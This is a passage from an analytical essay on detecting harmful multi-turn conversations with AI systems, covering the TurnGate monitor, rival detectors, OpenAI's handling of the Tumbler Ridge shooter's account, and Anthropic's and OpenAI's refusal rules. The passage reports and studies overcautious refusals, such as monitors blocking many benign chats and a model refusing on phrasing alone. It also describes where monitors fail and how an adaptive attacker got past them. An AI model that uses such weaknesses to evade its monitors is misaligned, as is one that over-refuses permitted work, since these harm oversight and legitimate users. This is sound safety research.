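| GPT-5.2, reading the conversation and draft reply | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
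| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TurnGate stopped about 82% of the harmful conversations at or before closure, far more than the ready-made guards. The model trained with one label per conversation stopped even more, but it also blocked 39% of the benign ones. It had learned which conversations ended badly but had no information about when they became dangerous. This is good evidence that labeling individual turns is worth the effort.

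Reinforcement learning more than halved the number of harmful conversations that TurnGate missed. Most of the newly caught ones were blocked early. Early blocks rose by about 13 percentage points, while exact blocks rose by 7. Training therefore made TurnGate much more likely to block harmful conversations and somewhat better at blocking them at the right turn.

The results are weaker evidence that a monitor has to read the replies. GPT-5.2 missed far more attacks when it had the replies than when it read only the user's messages, but its instructions also differed. It had to judge whether the latest exchange produced harmful content when it had the replies, and whether the whole series of requests had a malicious purpose when it didn't. An instruction to look at one exchange could easily lead a model to overlook harm that builds up gradually. A cleaner test would train two versions of TurnGate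 in the same way, one with the replies and one without.

TurnGate also blocked about one benign conversation in six. That rate would be intolerable in an ordinary chat service, but it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Anthropic's system, because Shen and colleagues chose benign conversations that resemble attacks. The test's roughly 1,200 benign dialogues are also less informative than their number suggests, because they came from only 60 requests, and dialogues based on the same request are likely to pose the same difficulties.

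With the illustrative scores and equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations, TurnGate would average about 0.25, while a monitor that never blocked anything would average −0.5. Never blocking would do better if fewer than about 15% of conversations were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, so a monitor's value depends heavily on how rare attackers are. It depends just as much on the penalty for a miss, and −2 is probably far too mild for information about chemical weapons.

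The task is also easier on fixed transcripts than in actual use. When Shen and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt to TurnGate's decisions and try again, it achieved 26% of its goals when allowed the fewest attempts and just under 68% when allowed the most. The alternatives to TurnGate that they tested did worse.

### Does TurnGate detect intent?

Shen and colleagues describe their task as detecting malicious intent, but they also point out that the same series of harmless-looking questions may come from an attacker or from someone with no bad purpose. This makes their description hard to accept as it stands.

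In the chocolate example, the assistant tells the owner and the neighbour the same amount. If that information is enough for the neighbour to poison a dog, it is enough for the owner too, though she never would. Whether information is sufficient for a specified goal depends on what the assistant has delivered, not on what the recipient wants. Yet the neighbour's conversation has a closure turn of 1 and the owner's has none, because the definition uses each user's actual goal.

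If the two transcripts are identical, TurnGate can at best act on the probability *p* that such a transcript comes from an attacker. If the draft reply would complete the information, then with the illustrative scores, blocking is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Passing the reply and never blocking later is worth −2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 3*p*. Blocking is therefore better if *p* is above 0.4. At that threshold, three of every five people the monitor blocks are innocent, even though it is working as designed.

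Another problem is that t* is defined in terms of a goal that TurnGate is never given. TurnGate could treat every conversation as if any harmful goal might lie behind it, but then it would have to withhold the chocolate answer from everyone, along with much of ordinary chemistry and medicine. It could infer a likely goal from the conversation. Or it could learn to recognise the habits of the program that wrote the harmful dialogues, without representing any goal. Shen and colleagues say that it relies on learned patterns of adversarial reasoning, which could mean either inferring a goal or recognising those habits. Training rewards both equally, as long as the decisions are right.

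Tests suggest that what TurnGate learns about one subject only partly carries over to others. A version trained on cybersecurity missed 20.8% of cybersecurity attacks, while one trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of them. On chemistry attacks, the miss rate rose from 11.8% with chemistry training to 41.2% with cybersecurity training. Inferring intent may be only part of the difficulty, since a monitor that correctly guesses a user's aim also needs to know the subject to judge when the user has enough information to achieve it.

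The labels add to the confusion. For the benign dialogues, the judging model assessed only whether the assistant had fully answered the user's question, not whether the information would suffice for some harmful goal. Shen and colleagues set t* to infinity for all of these dialogues by definition. In the one about drug trafficking, the user's last question is about when and where border enforcement is weak. A smuggler could use the answer, but the dialogue counts as benign because it grew from a request to define drug trafficking, so GPT-5.2 was marked wrong for blocking that answer.

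The harmful labels depend on both the simulated user's purpose and the information delivered, while the benign labels depend on purpose alone. Berlin and Swanda's scheme labels intent and content separately. TurnGate makes a single decision for both, so a block doesn't show whether a suspicious series of questions or a dangerous reply triggered it.

Even a perfect judge might not find a single correct closure turn. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can vary with the judging model and with what the attacker already knows, so they call their labels estimates. For example, a chemist may need only the last of four facts, and for that user the closure turn is the one that supplies it.

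TurnGate is best described as detecting when a conversation that resembles an attack has supplied enough information to be dangerous. This is useful, and may be all a company needs for most refusals. But it is a poor basis for conclusions about a particular user, because someone who asks the same questions for an innocent reason will get the same result.

### Other detectors of whole conversations

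In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that three models replied safely to harmful requests 85% to 100% of the time in the first turn but only 15% to 44% of the time by the end of long conversations. Several other teams built detectors for whole conversations in 2026. These detectors differ mainly in how they store what has happened so far.

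A stateful detector keeps a running summary of the conversation and updates it after each turn, so it needn't reread the whole transcript. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) describes a detector that does this with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. The detector had an F1 score of 0.84 for detecting attacks spread over several turns, compared with 0.67 for two widely available guards, and took under 20 milliseconds on an inexpensive graphics processor. But the summary may drop a detail that seems unimportant at first, such as a complaint about a neighbour's dog, before a later question makes it matter.

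In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) instead use a hierarchical detector. One part encodes each turn separately, and a second part compares the turns and can look back at particular words. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 score of 0.939 and wrongly flagged 2.8% of safe conversations, while Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 score of 0.869 and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the researchers replaced the second part with a simple average of the turns, the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%. This suggests that much of the evidence of an attack lies in particular turns and how they relate to each other.

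This detector reads the conversation only up to the user's last message, whereas TurnGate and the exchange classifier treat the assistant's final reply as essential. Leaving out that reply lets the system act before the assistant writes it. But Hu and colleagues label a training conversation as an attack only if the assistant produced harmful content, so when the harm lies entirely in the last reply, their detector has to predict it from the question. The detector also keeps only the most recent 24 turns, so it would miss a user's threat near the start of a very long conversation.

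*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises detectors, including TurnGate, that read a whole conversation but reduce it to one score. Its own system checks a request separately for intent, context and consistency, and blocks it if it fails any of them. Separate checks make it easier to see why the system blocked a request. But all three run before the assistant replies, so this system also can't use the evidence in the reply.

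The scores of these detectors are not comparable. Each team used different conversations, and only TurnGate's F1 score of 0.70 also accounts for when the detector blocks. A detector can also do well on the kind of conversation it was built for and badly on others. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, the small version of Llama Guard 3 scored only 0.695 at ranking human-written attacks above harmless chats, but 0.996 on artificial ones.

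Mishra and colleagues' own classifier ranked the human-written attacks much better, but an operator also has to choose a score above which the system intervenes. With the threshold they had set on artificial conversations, the classifier caught only 20.7% of the human-written attacks. It still scored most of them higher than harmless chats, but not high enough to reach the threshold.

One of their simpler methods sounded plausible but did much worse than guessing. It added up three signs of trouble: how far the conversation had moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the assistant had disclosed, and whether refusals were becoming rarer. On attacks and harmless chats of equal length, it scored 0.083, while guessing would be expected to score 0.5. People who chat for pleasure change the subject constantly, while the attackers in this collection mostly stayed on one subject.

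Counting turns was enough for a perfect score on one collection, but conversation length can also mislead in subtler ways. Hu and colleagues report that their detector gives much more weight to late turns in attacks than in safe conversations, and conclude that it has learned to look for escalation. The same pattern could arise if the attacks in their sample were longer, since only a long conversation has a twenty-first turn. In TurnGate's data, harmful dialogues stop at the closure turn, while benign ones continue until the assistant has fully answered the question. A monitor could therefore improve its score somewhat by learning how many turns an attack usually takes. Researchers could measure this effect by testing a monitor that receives only the turn number.

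## The Tumbler Ridge account

TurnGate and Anthropic's exchange classifier decide whether a reply reaches the user. Companies that monitor chats sometimes have to make a more serious decision about whether to report a user to the police. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025 over the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. It banned the account but did not contact the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead two family members at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

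### A ban but no call to the police

OpenAI gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, two days after a meeting with several ministers. In the letter, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account and that human reviewers then banned her for breaking OpenAI's rules. They also considered referring the case to the police but did not, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what they could see. After the attack, once her name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and told the police about it.

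The people suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026). OpenAI has confirmed only that its staff considered a referral and decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. Both versions could be true if the reviewers recommended a referral and someone more senior overruled them. In that case, people with access to the same conversations reached opposite conclusions about them, much as the models did about the user who wanted to build a botnet "for learning".

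Outsiders can't yet judge who was right. The flagged conversations concerned gun violence, but most of the details known publicly come from lawsuits and the press. For example, The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) recounts a November report in *Mother Jones*, which quoted unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer. That exchange would count heavily against the reviewers' decision if they could have read it in June 2025, but they had no chance to consider it if it took place later, on the second ChatGPT account.

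### Target, means and timing

O'Leary says OpenAI has made its referral criteria "more flexible" because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence with ChatGPT. This implies that reviewers had previously looked for those details in the conversation, although the letter doesn't quote the old criteria. Publicly, OpenAI had said only that it might go to the police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others".

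Reviewers have good reasons to look for a target, means and timing. Angry people often write that they hate someone, but few name a weapon and a day. Someone who has settled those details has probably moved from wishing to planning, and the police can use the details to decide whom to protect and how quickly to act. A reviewer who requires all three will seldom report a novelist or a person who is only venting anger.

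The drawback is that users have little reason to mention all three. The man in conversation B identified the dog he wanted gone and asked about chocolate, but he didn't say when he would use it. Even if he had been writing about a person, his conversation would not have met the test's timing requirement. People mostly tell an assistant only what it needs to know to answer them. Someone planning an attack doesn't need to ask about weapons if they already have one, or about the location if they already know it. Missing details are therefore weak evidence that the user has no plan, and sometimes they are missing because the plan is well advanced.

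Like a classifier of public commitments, the old criterion misses users who keep quiet about their plans.

It is also possible that Van Rootselaar had no plan in June 2025. She carried out the attack in February, about eight months after the ban, and people can form an intention in much less time than that, so the attack doesn't show what she intended in June. If she had not yet decided on anything, the reviewers were correct that there was no imminent planning, though the police might still have wanted to know about her.

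### From planning to risk

OpenAI described its revised procedure in *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account or conversation. Trained staff then review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, in which staff use structured criteria to assess the level of risk. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or timing.

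In June 2025 the reviewers looked for imminent and credible *planning*. They now look for imminent and credible *risk*, which can be high even if the user has not decided to do anything. A man who has lost his job, talks constantly about past shootings and says he has nothing left to live for may have no intention of hurting anyone today, but a psychologist could reasonably worry about what he might do next month. This small change in wording means that reviewers must predict what users may do as well as interpret what they have said.

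O'Leary writes that under the revised protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today". This is a serious admission, but it is hard to know how much of it reflects the change in protocol. The people who made this judgement already knew about the shooting, and almost any violent conversation looks more ominous to a reader who knows that its author later killed eight people. The revised standard also still requires the risk to be imminent, and the attack was eight months away, so either reviewers now interpret "imminent" loosely or hindsight partly explains their judgement.

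OpenAI could test this by giving reviewers a few hundred old cases, including this one, without telling them what happened next, and seeing whether they pick out this account and how many others they would also send to the police. The number of others matters because catching Van Rootselaar along with 5,000 other people is very different from catching her along with five.

OpenAI may have changed its criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary says that the company began working on them with outside experts "several months" before the letter. If so, it could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have found the June account in time. Reviewing old cases would take staff away from new ones, but companies should do it when their criteria change, because a banned user can still be dangerous and the company can no longer see what they are doing.

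### Notes carried from one chat to the next

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a measure that affects ChatGPT's own replies. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a person may show subtle signs of a harmful purpose in one conversation and make a related request in another, where it looks innocent. A model trained for safety reasoning now writes short factual notes about such signs, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then try to calm the user, withhold details or suggest something safer.

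The notes concern suicide, self-harm and harm to others, though OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI keeps the notes for a "limited time" but doesn't say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when the model should write a note, how much earlier context may be relevant, and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

Suppose the neighbour tells ChatGPT on Monday that the barking keeps him awake and that he wants the dog gone. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks, "How much chocolate is dangerous for a dog?" A system that starts afresh with each chat receives only a question that a worried owner might ask. A note from Monday would restore the evidence that made conversation B suspicious. OpenAI's categories may not cover threats to dogs, but the same thing could happen with a threat to a person.

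A good note would record that the user wrote that he wanted his neighbour's dog gone, not that he was planning to poison it. The plan is only an inference, which the user could overturn by explaining that he is about to spread cocoa-shell mulch, which is toxic to dogs, where the dog digs. A model needs the user's words to see what the inference was based on and reconsider it. OpenAI describes the notes as factual, which suggests that it wants them to record what users wrote.

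Notes also require a way to link one person's chats. If they are tied to an account, they don't help when someone who has been banned opens another, as Van Rootselaar did. OpenAI already had a system for spotting people who return after a ban, and O'Leary promised to strengthen it.

### How much better did ChatGPT become?

OpenAI tested the changes on artificial conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply. It reported these improvements:

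| Subject | Within one long conversation | Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after the changes, or say whether the percentages are relative. If ChatGPT had given the safe reply in 40% of tests, a 50% relative improvement would raise that to 60%, while a gain of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90%. The missing baselines also make it impossible to compare the rows. An improvement of 16% may be small because the changes did little for threats to others, or because ChatGPT already handled most of those tests well.

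The figures do put a limit on how well ChatGPT did before. No rate can exceed 100%, so the old rate was at most 66% if the 52% improvement was relative, or 48% if it was in percentage points. Either way, ChatGPT had failed at least a third of the tests in which signs of harm to others were spread across conversations. These cases were deliberately difficult, so it would have failed far less often in ordinary use. Still, this is fairly good evidence that a model that handles each conversation separately misses many of these signs.

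OpenAI also had the notes themselves scored in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. If 1 is the lowest mark, the factuality average could mean that two-thirds of the notes got a 4 for a trivial slip and the rest were perfect, or that about one note in six was completely wrong. A factual error in a note matters more than one in an ordinary reply, because it can affect later conversations without the user knowing.

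OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. That is reassuring for most people, who will seldom have a note relevant to what they are asking. But it is weak evidence about crime writers or researchers who study massacres, whose innocent chats are the most likely to produce notes. A better test of the notes' drawbacks would study people like them.

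### One user in a million

Even a very accurate detector will mostly flag innocent people if few users are planning violence. O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions of users". Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users and that one in a million is planning an attack. Suppose its detector flags 99% of those people and 0.1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 99 of the 100 planners. It also flags 0.1% of the other 99,999,900 users, or about 100,000 people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Catching the last planner would barely change that proportion. For about half of its flags to be correct, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million, a thousand times lower.

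Further evidence can help if it comes from somewhere else. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among people who are planning violence than among those who are not. Suppose an investigator can find some outside fact, such as a recent threat reported by a relative, for half of the flagged planners but for only 0.5% of the people flagged by mistake. The likelihood ratio is then 100, and the numbers change as follows:

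| Group | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | about 100,000 | about 0.1% |
| Flagged, with the outside fact | about 50 | about 500 | about 9% |

The outside fact makes a flag nearly a hundred times more likely to be correct, but ten out of eleven people in the last row are still innocent. Requiring that fact would also miss half of the planners in this example. A second, independent fact of the same strength would raise the probability that a flag is correct to about 91%.

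Independent evidence is hard to get. A human reviewer who reads the flagged conversation understands it better than a classifier and can rule out obvious fiction, but both are judging the same words. If a user's dark jokes fooled the classifier, they may fool the reviewer too. Police records are closer to independent evidence. CP24 reports that officers had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times before the shooting and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act. The police and OpenAI therefore each had information the other lacked, and neither could combine it without a referral. Such a history would probably have a likelihood ratio well below 100, though, because the great majority of people with similar records never attack anyone.

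The assumed false-alarm rate is also optimistic, because it applies to each user rather than each conversation. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations and its mistakes are independent, someone who has 100 such conversations has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

A company could still be right to refer some people. At a 9% probability, referring everyone in the last row is worthwhile if a correct referral does more than about ten times as much good as a mistaken one does harm, and a correct referral that prevented a school shooting would easily meet that condition. At 0.1%, the ratio has to be about 1,000 to one. Some people would accept that too, but the police would have to visit 100,000 people, some of whom would be frightened or in crisis when armed officers arrived. Many correct referrals would also fail to prevent the attack, which reduces their average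 benefit.

A company can respond more mildly when the evidence is weaker. A cautious reply does an innocent user very little harm, a ban does more, and a visit from the police can do a great deal, so it makes sense for each step to require more evidence than the one before. OpenAI was reasonable to set a lower threshold for bans than for referrals to the police, and the dispute is about how far apart the two thresholds should be.

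OpenAI made over 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for this figure. If 9% of 200 referrals were correct, 18 would concern someone planning violence and 182 would not, but the true share could be far higher or lower. Readers would need to know how many accounts the reviewers examined and what the police found. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which could include both.

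### What the plaintiffs and OpenAI argue

The family of a girl whom Van Rootselaar seriously injured was among the first to sue. Chiang's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026) reports that victims' families had filed seven lawsuits in the federal court for northern California by September 2026, and that staff and students from the school then added 30 more. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new cases because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

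The province itself sued on 21 September. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes the province's claim that a warning to the police could have prevented the attack. The province wants damages for the costs of recovery, including replacing the school, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence. By mid-November there were 41 cases, including one brought by the local school district.

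The plaintiffs' main argument is that OpenAI was negligent. Its system had flagged the account, its staff had read the conversations, and the plaintiffs say two of them had recommended calling the authorities. This makes the case stronger than a complaint that a company failed to notice one dangerous person among millions. The base-rate calculation applies when the company knows only that a detector flagged someone, but here staff had also read the conversations.

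Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist. A California court decision requires therapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The comparison has some merit, because people do confide in chatbots as they might in a therapist. But a therapist treats a limited number of patients, knows who they are and can ask them in person about a worrying remark. OpenAI's reviewers were reading text from a stranger, which they saw only because an automated system had flagged it.

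OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company said that they involve the province's police, mental health care, gun laws and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could leave some families with little compensation.

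In a motion filed on 18 November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the judge to dismiss every case. They argue that they had no duty to warn the police and that the rule for therapists does not cover them, since neither they nor ChatGPT are licensed psychotherapists. That is a good answer to the claim that the existing rule already applies, but a weaker one to the argument that courts should extend it. They also argue that constitutional free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots as it covers books and video games. This argument seems to fit complaints about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar much better than the complaint that the company failed to call the police.

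OpenAI's apology and its rule change may matter less as admissions than they seem to. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that in April Altman said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police, and that Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient". O'Leary had already written that the company would refer the account if it were deciding today. A company can regret a decision and change its rules without having had a legal duty to act differently at the time. If courts treated every improvement as a confession, companies would have a reason not to improve.

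It is also uncertain what a referral would have achieved. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and had not prevented the attack. A report about violent chats might have led them to search for weapons, or they might have filed it and done nothing more. The plaintiffs don't have to show that a referral would certainly have prevented the attack, but they need a plausible account of what officers would have done in the eight months they would have had.

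### Privacy

To compare or report conversations, a company must keep and examine them. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know. They may be exploring a frightening thought or looking for a way out of it. If they believe a stranger may read the conversation and send it to the police, some will stop writing, including some whom a calm reply would have helped. The base-rate calculation strengthens this objection, because nearly everyone a detector flags will have planned nothing.

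OpenAI replies that it limits what reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential, and that its safety notes are narrow and rarely used. But users cannot opt out completely. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat does not appear in the user's history, but that the company can still store it for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Turning off memory does not stop ChatGPT from using limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. The obvious reason is that the people these safeguards are meant for could otherwise turn them off.

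The theory of common ground helps explain another problem with the notes, which is that ChatGPT can rely on remarks the user doesn't know are part of the conversation. When a friend brings up something you said last week, you both know it is part of the conversation, and you can explain or withdraw it. A user who starts a new chat with memory turned off has every reason to think that last week's remarks are not part of it. The man with the mulch won't think to mention the mulch if he doesn't know that his complaint about the dog led to the guarded answer. ChatGPT could reduce this problem by telling users when an earlier chat has affected its reply, though that would also show a real poisoner what had given him away.

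Keeping a note and reporting a person need separate justifications. A note that makes one reply more careful does limited harm if it is wrong, provided it expires. Reporting someone gives their name, and the suspicion about them, to people with the power to detain them. Someone could consistently accept keeping notes and demand much stronger evidence for reporting.

Records that a company keeps for safety can also become public. OpenAI asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the ongoing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the US act applies to ChatGPT, and she called its reference to the province's law vague. The police had not asked for secrecy,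 and the province opposed it. Corley also refused to redact possible sexual content, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had described herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases.

She set the release for 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs themselves had wanted to withhold. The two sides have 14 days to meet and agree on a narrow proposal for keeping those sealed. Her ruling concerned access to the records and did not decide whether OpenAI should have called the police.

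## Refusal rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Human reviewers see only the conversations that an automated system flags. In the rest, the model decides whether to help, guided by its developer's written rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such rules, and neither expects its model to discover what a user privately wants. Anthropic asks its model to consider everyone who might plausibly have sent the same message, while OpenAI asks its model to go by what the user has said and what its reply would make possible.

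Anthropic's rules for Claude are in a constitution published in January 2026, separate from the one it uses to train its weapons classifiers. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI relies more on specific rules. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, so detailed guidance makes its behaviour more predictable. The difference is one of degree, since Anthropic also has a few absolute prohibitions and OpenAI leaves many decisions to the model's judgement.

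### Everyone who might have sent the message

Claude usually can't check who is writing, so Anthropic suggests in the constitution that Claude imagine the full range of people who could plausibly send a message in a given context, and choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or one in a million, could use the help to hurt others. Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefits are large.

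Suppose 1,000 people send the same question and five of them want to misuse the answer. Each of the 995 honest senders gains one unit of benefit from an answer, and refusing everyone provides zero units.

| Harm per misuse | Total benefit | Total harm | Value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 995 | 50 | +945 |
| 10,000 | 995 | 50,000 | −49,005 |

Claude should answer in the first case and refuse in the second, although the senders are the same. The result changes when the harm per misuse passes 199 (995 ÷ 5). More generally, if a share *q* of senders would misuse the answer, each honest sender gains *b*, and each misuse does harm *h*, then answering is better when (1 − *q*)*b* > *qh*.

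Claude has to guess *q* because nobody has counted the senders, but a rough guess is often good enough. If the harm is 10, answering is still better when 90 of the 1,000 senders are ill-intentioned, and if the harm is 10,000, refusing is better even when only one is. The guess matters most when answering and refusing have nearly equal value. If the harm is 199, for example, answering is worth +200 with four ill-intentioned senders and −200 with six.

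An estimate of harm should count only the harm that the answer adds. If only one in 100 ill-intentioned senders needs Claude's help to succeed, the average harm from answering one of them falls from 10,000 to 100. Answering all 1,000 people then has a net benefit of 495. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to consider how much its help adds to what is freely available.

This method sets a policy for everyone who sends a given message instead of judging one speaker's intent. The woman whose dog has eaten chocolate and the neighbour who wants to poison a dog get the same answer if they send the same words, and their intentions affect the decision only through *q*. A refusal is therefore not an accusation, and Claude can tell the user so. But honest people may reasonably resent being refused. In the second row of the table, 995 of them go without help because five others intend harm. The best defence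 of refusing them is that nothing in the message lets Claude tell the two groups apart.

### Stated purposes

Messages that state a purpose come from a different group of people than messages that don't. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to give more latitude to someone asking about maximum doses of a medicine if there is good evidence that the person is a doctor, but warns that people also pose as doctors to get around safeguards.

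Suppose that 200 of the 995 honest senders are nurses who would mention their job, and that one of the five ill-intentioned senders would falsely claim to be a nurse. Then one in 201 of the people who say they are nurses is ill-intentioned, almost exactly the original proportion. If four of the five would lie, the proportion rises to four in 204, or about 2%, so the claim is weak evidence against the person making it. The locked-out user's "my flat" is unreliable for the same reason, since an ill-intentioned sender could also say it.

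A stated harmful purpose has a much stronger effect. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude should help a user who asks how to reset the password to an online bank account, but not one who asks how to reset a grandmother's password in order to steal her money. Most people who want this information would do no harm with it, but most of them would not send the second message. Suppose ten people do send it, and six mean it while four are joking or testing the model. If each harmless answer is worth 1 and each misuse does only 10 in harm, answering all ten is worth 4 − 60, or −56.

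Earlier turns matter in the same way, because the relevant senders are then everyone whose conversation has gone like this one so far, and a threat three turns ago changes who is in that group. Anthropic lists signs of harmful intent in the conversation among the things Claude should weigh. An earlier version of Anthropic's document, which became public in late 2025, more explicitly allowed Claude to remain wary for the rest of a conversation after a user had stated a violent purpose, even if the user then claimed to be joking. Anthropic also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence.

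### What the user has indicated

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a rule called "Assume best intentions". If a request is ambiguous and has some acceptable interpretations, the model should adopt one of them and not judge the user. For example, if someone types only "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders can legally trade shares.

Two other rules limit this one. The first forbids some content whatever the user's purpose. The model must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, for instance, even to a historian. Under the second, the model should refuse to help users who indicate an illicit purpose, even with information it would give in another context.

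Two examples illustrate the second rule. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. If a user asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume to make sure of getting enough explosives, the model should refuse the whole request. It should not give the volume even for an ordinary sphere of the same size.

Refusing this calculation prevents very little harm, since the formula is in school geometry books and the user can open a new chat and ask about a sphere. OpenAI instead objects that helping would implicitly endorse the illicit behaviour, which is close to the commitment theorists' view. The second user has declared a purpose, and supplying the number would mean going along with it. The first user may also want to build a bomb but hasn't said so.

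The many-senders calculation can also lead to refusal. If hardly anyone who announces a plan to build a bomb has an innocent use for the volume, answering brings almost no benefit, so even a tiny harm justifies refusing. The two approaches differ more over obvious jokes. The calculation could favour answering if enough senders were joking, whereas the response from OpenAI's model depends on whether a joke counts as indicating intent.

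OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since October 2025. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the rules on intent. The August update clarified how the model should handle false or unsupported premises, and included some small changes that the notes do not specify.

### Judging the reply

In September 2025, OpenAI also changed the Model Spec's style of refusal to "safe completion", a method it had introduced with GPT-5 a month earlier. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) criticizes OpenAI's older approach, which trained models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance. It answered the first in full and refused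 the second, which differed mainly in asking the model to "tell me how" to do it. The second wording reveals little about the user's intent, so o3 seems to have reacted to phrasing more than to evidence of intent.

Safe completion limits a reply mainly according to whether it would make wrongdoing materially easier. For instance, a model can answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques, but not with working instructions. In the first of two training stages, a model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy and works out a reply. A second model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and reply from the request alone. It can answer directly, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest an alternative.

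The second stage uses reinforcement learning. One grader scores each reply's safety, *s*, and another scores its helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is *h* × *s*. A reply can be helpful either by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. With some illustrative scores, the rewards might look like this:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
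| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation and safer alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with one borderline passage | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The scoring now rewards the model for doing better than a bare refusal. But because the scores are multiplied, a slightly unsafe reply can outscore a completely safe one if it is helpful enough, as the last row shows. How often this happens depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline passages.

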